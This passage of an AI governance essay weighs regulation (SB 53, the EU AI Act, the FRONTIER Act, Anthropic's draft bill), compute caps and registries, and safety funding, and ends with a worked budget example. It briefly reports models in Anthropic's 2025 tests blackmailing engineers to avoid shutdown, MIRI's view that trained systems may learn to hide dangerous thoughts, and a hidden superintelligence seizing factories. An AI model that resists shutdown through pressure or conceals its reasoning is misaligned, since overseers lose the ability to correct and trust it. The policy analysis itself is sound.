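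In the discussion of Plan A's announcement, one participant went further than Davidson and proposed dismantling the chip industry, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. One of the plan's authors replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had many. The participant answered that such a project would have no robot factories or drone armies to take over, and would have to build its own in plain sight. Whether scarcity or abundance is safer therefore depends on what a superintelligence could do with a single hidden data centre. If it could cause a catastrophe from there, governments should keep chips scarce and focus on finding the hidden ones. If it would need factories first, other countries would have time to notice and respond, and the case for spreading power is much stronger.

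## What each view asks of regulation, compute controls and research funding

Treaties on chips are still a long way off, but lawmakers and funders are already making smaller choices that depend on what governance is for. Buying time for alignment requires rules that slow developers down and a clear test for lifting those rules. If the aim is to build lasting institutions, the rules must be able to run for decades, so they need continued funding and ways for people to amend them and appeal against them.

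### Regulation

The two views imply different versions of a rule that no company may release an advanced model until testers approve it. On the time-buying view, the law should specify the evidence that would end the restriction, such as an alignment method that has worked on several generations of models, and drafting errors matter less because the law will expire. On the institutional view, the approval requirement is permanent. The regulator licenses the testers, updates their standards and removes those who do poor work, while developers can appeal and injured people can sue.

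The level-by-level approval that Carlsmith prefers falls in between, because nobody would assume that alignment had been solved once and for all. He thinks the standard might have to change if unapproved projects were catching up. This is realistic, but it means that those projects could weaken the rules for everyone else just by making progress.

Liability fits the institutional view much better. It can make a company more careful for as long as the company exists, but it does not delay AI development by itself. It also fails for the largest disasters, because a company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $50 trillion of damage, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

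The laws now in force mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. They can be fined for breaking their published commitments, but the law gives no official the power to stop a model. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, noted that it would formalise what many leading companies already did.

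The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine these developers and make them restrict or withdraw a model. However, LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines a serious incident for AI systems but not for the models inside them, because legislators added the rules on models late, after ChatGPT appeared.

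The most detailed proposal in the United States is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would have the government license independent organisations to assess the largest developers, and revoke a licence if new technology made an assessor's methods obsolete.

Officials could also order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The first order would last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last another 90 days. Officials could renew it only by making a new finding, and would have to lift it once the danger had passed. Anyone who deliberately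 broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

These orders buy time, but each covers only one model. They would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted to slow the whole industry for that reason would have to find an imminent danger in each model or ask Congress for new authority.

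Two other provisions should worry people on both sides. The first would have assessors judge whether a company had reduced a model's risks enough for the expected benefits to outweigh them. An assessor who accepted Bostrom's estimate of a 1,400-year life expectancy might then approve a very dangerous launch. The second would limit the Act to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model with 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years and escape the rules. The European threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can raise or lower it.

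Anthropic circulated a weaker draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model, and that no other agency could suspend one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. The draft required the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model, but not the harm of not blocking it. Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research.

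Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft translated the company's published ideas but left out some of what it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Amodei gave critics a long answer on 7 December, which Ifeng (2026) published in Chinese in *Anthropic CEO Amodei Will Personally Push for US AI Guardrails*. Amodei, who had not read the draft himself, admitted that it should not have looked like a complete bill and that it overrode too many state laws. He was unsure whether Anthropic would write another bill, but promised to support laws that fit the five principles in his November essay.

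Amodei defended the role of the courts. In his experience, agencies that can block whatever they like often become lenient because nobody makes them work carefully, while agencies that must justify their decisions are stricter. This may be true, and it is a good argument for appeals, but the FRONTIER Act also requires written findings, a hearing and court review of final orders. The important difference is that if a case took 45 days, people could keep using the model throughout under Anthropic's draft, while under the Act the developer would have to stop first. Stopping first is much safer if the harm might be irreversible.

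| Text | Who checks the developer | Can officials stop a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The state, against the company's published commitments | No | In force |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Yes | In force for general-purpose models |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed assessors | Yes, for limited periods | Not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Only through a court | Not introduced |

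The FRONTIER Act is pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would add a duty of care, which could make companies liable for carelessness. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation had largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

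All three American proposals would override some state laws. In June, according to Quartz (2026), Anthropic wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own plan. Amodei now says federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. The freedom to exceed it matters most on the institutional view, because states can correct a weak federal law and test rules that Congress has not considered. Amodei credits SB 53 with making stronger state bills possible, and considers the law that followed in Illinois the strongest in the country. Someone who wants a national pause may care less about the states, unless Congress fails to act.

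None of these texts would slow AI research in general. Most of what they impose is permanent duties to disclose and assess, so they fit the institutional view better. However, only the European law and the FRONTIER Act would let officials change the rules substantially without going back to legislators. People who want a year or more for alignment research would need a separate law, such as the compute cap or waiting period that the AI Futures Project studied.

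### Compute controls

A temporary cap on compute can be fairly crude, because it only needs to hold back the few companies near the frontier until alignment research catches up.

The difficulty comes when the cap ends. Suppose governments hold training runs at their present size for four years while the world's stock of chips doubles every year. If they then lift the cap all at once, developers can suddenly use 16 times as much compute. If governments instead let the cap double every six months, the cap gains one doubling a year on the stock and takes another four years to catch up. A four-year cap with a gradual exit therefore needs inspectors for eight years, and its supporters have to plan for an institution that lasts that long.

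A permanent registry instead records who owns advanced chips and where they are, without necessarily limiting how many anyone may have. Governments could use it to check compliance with a treaty, find a stolen shipment or see whether one company was gaining control of too much compute. Because it has no end date, it causes no sudden jump. But an ambitious leader could use the same records to find computers to seize, so the institutional view also requires limits on who can see the registry and an independent court where anyone who loses a licence can appeal.

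Supporters of both views might fund shared access to compute, but for different people. On the time-buying view, the money should go to alignment researchers and outside testers, who need powerful models to study. On the institutional view, universities, small companies and poorer countries also need access, so that a few firms do not control everything useful. SB 53 takes a modest step in this direction with a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

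Broader access to compute creates more places where somebody might train a dangerous model. A government can reduce this risk by offering time in monitored data centres instead of chips, and by letting most users run and study existing models but not train large new ones. Export controls are harder to reconcile with a permanent system, because they exclude some of the governments whose cooperation the system would need.

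### Research funding

Public figures give only a rough idea of where the money goes. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project that July with £15 million, and new partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants of about $34 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI, but these went to both technical and policy groups.

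Spending on advocacy is harder to add up, partly because American law limits how much charities can lobby, so some of the money goes through political groups. Leading the Future, a group opposed to strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. A funder who moves from research to advocacy therefore faces opponents who can respond to each donation with a larger one.

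After two decades of technical work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication first, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. MIRI's *The Problem* explains this pessimism. Developers grow modern AI systems through training and cannot check which goals the training has produced. If they penalise dangerous thoughts, a system may learn to hide them. Developers usually learn by failing and trying again, but a first failure with a superintelligence could leave no chance to try again. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

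Even if all this is right, a poor chance of solving alignment justifies MIRI's shift to working on a halt only if its staff can do more to bring about a halt than to solve alignment. MIRI believes they can, though its draft treaty shows how much would have to go right for a halt to happen.

The forum post *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment* makes a similar case for an audience of effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good. It shares Nielsen's worry that alignment research speeds up AI, and also argues that outsiders cannot study the newest models and that a competing company might ignore a safeguard that slowed it down and cost it money. The point about outsiders is weaker now that companies have begun to give outside evaluators access, but most independent researchers still have none.

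In another online debate about funding, one participant thought, much as Nielsen does, that companies would adopt a cheap solution without being asked, since shares are worth nothing if the shareholders are dead. That holds only if the solution costs the owners less than they gain from it. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the company is worth $800 billion. Its owners would gain $8 billion on average, so they would pay $5 billion for the safeguard but not $10 billion, although the rest of the world would gain far more. The practices in SB 53 were cheap enough that many companies had adopted them before the law required it, but a delay of several years would cost the owners more than they would gain.

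The same participant thought that people should fund both kinds of work, since few researchers would make good lobbyists or vice versa. The advocate on the other side agreed that industry would take up most good technical ideas, but objected that funders favoured governance research over persuading anyone to act on it. The choice between governance research and advocacy is a separate one, and it is important for the institutional view. Another paper on how to license auditors does little good if nobody takes it to a legislature, but advocates who campaign without a workable bill may end up with a bad one.

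Carlsmith wants a large effort on restraint but rejects the idea that almost all safety researchers should give up technical work. Even if alignment is hard, he thinks it is well worth learning how to make AI systems that can safely do alignment research. He also regards restraint as an especially political problem, which may be harder to hand over to AI. This could be a reason for people who are good at advocacy to choose it, because AI might soon contribute a great deal of research but much less political support. That prospect also gives technical funders a reason to pay first for work that makes AI systems that do research trustworthy.

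### How forecasts change the strategy

One commenter on the forum post pointed out that the most useful governance work also depends on how hard alignment is. Governments need ways to delay AI if alignment is hard, but should concentrate on misuse and war if it is easy. The commenter thought alignment was turning out to be easy, partly because language models did not resist being shut down. That evidence is out of date, since some models in Anthropic's 2025 tests blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

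The 2024 comparison of cooperative development, a race for advantage and a global moratorium added a second forecast, how long it will be before AI can fully replace a remote worker. Cooperative development here means regulating companies while developing defences. In a race, one country or alliance tries to build aligned AI first and use it to protect itself from AI built by others. The table shows which strategy the comparison favoured in each case.

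| Time left | Alignment fairly easy | Moderately hard | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Race | Race or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation, with much stronger oversight | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |

If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins a race, because nobody could control the result. If more than 20 years are left, researchers might still find a solution, so countries could keep the benefits of AI in the meantime. If only about three years are left, a moratorium might be necessary even if alignment is easy, because society would not have time to prepare for misuse and conflict.

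Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecasts falls in the part of the table's top row where a moratorium may be needed, whatever they think about alignment. But the table assumes all three strategies are possible, and the researchers who drew it up thought a moratorium would be the hardest to achieve. A short deadline makes a moratorium more necessary but also leaves less time to negotiate it.

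The strategies also differ in how easily governments can switch away from them later. Governments that start with cooperation can tighten their rules into a moratorium, but after starting a race they will find it much harder to persuade rivals to trust them. Someone unsure which strategy is right therefore has a reason to avoid the race, even if it looks slightly better on current forecasts.

### One budget and two beliefs

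Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend, and its two directors disagree. One thinks alignment is fairly easy and that current methods will probably work with some improvement. The other thinks it is so hard that no method will work for decades.

The optimist and the pessimist would both fund better security at AI companies, because anyone who steals a model avoids every safeguard and treaty. Both would also fund independent auditors and ways to check how chips are used. The optimist wants these measures to prevent misuse and coups, while the pessimist wants them to enforce a halt.

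Only the optimist would put much money into improving how current models are trained or into using them as research assistants, and only the pessimist would fund theoretical work that might take 20 years, or a public campaign for a long halt. The next table gives invented scores for how much danger the foundation would remove by spending its whole budget on one thing.

| Purchase | If alignment is fairly easy | If alignment is very hard |
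|---|---|---|
| Research on current models | 3 | 0 |
| Security, auditors and verification | 2 | 1.5 |
| Campaign for a long halt | −1 | 3 |

The campaign has a negative score in the easy case because an unnecessary halt would lead to deaths and might concentrate power. If *q* is the chance that alignment is very hard, the expected scores are 3 − 3*q* for research, 2 − 0.5*q* for the shared purchases and −1 + 4*q* for the campaign. Research scores highest when *q* is below 40 per cent, the shared purchases when *q* is between 40 and 67 per cent, and the campaign when *q* is above 67 per cent.

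If the directors think the two cases are equally likely, the shared purchases score 1.75, compared with 1.5 for research and 1 for the campaign. Splitting the money evenly between research and the campaign scores 1.25. Real grants have diminishing returns, which would favour some mixture, but funding each director's favourite project can still be worse than buying what they both want.

Splitting the money is even worse if the projects interfere with each other. Some alignment research could bring forward the systems the campaign is trying to delay. A successful halt would deprive researchers of new models to study, unless its rules allowed supervised experiments. The directors could reduce both problems by prioritising research on detecting misbehaviour over research on making models more helpful, and by campaigning for a halt that allows safety work.

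They could also disagree over a weak federal bill that would override state rules. The optimist might accept it because it would bring in auditors quickly, while the pessimist might oppose it because it could prevent states from adopting anything stronger. A federal minimum that states can exceed would serve both.

The foundation might do better by first finding out which director is right. If it knew the answer, it would score 3 in either case. On these numbers, it could spend up to 42 per cent of its budget on finding out and still do as well as if it spent everything on the shared purchases. Researchers can test whether training that works on one generation of models still works on the next, though no experiment will settle the question completely. The directors should agree beforehand which results would change their minds. They should also keep some researchers and campaigners employed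 while they wait, because training people takes much longer than moving money.
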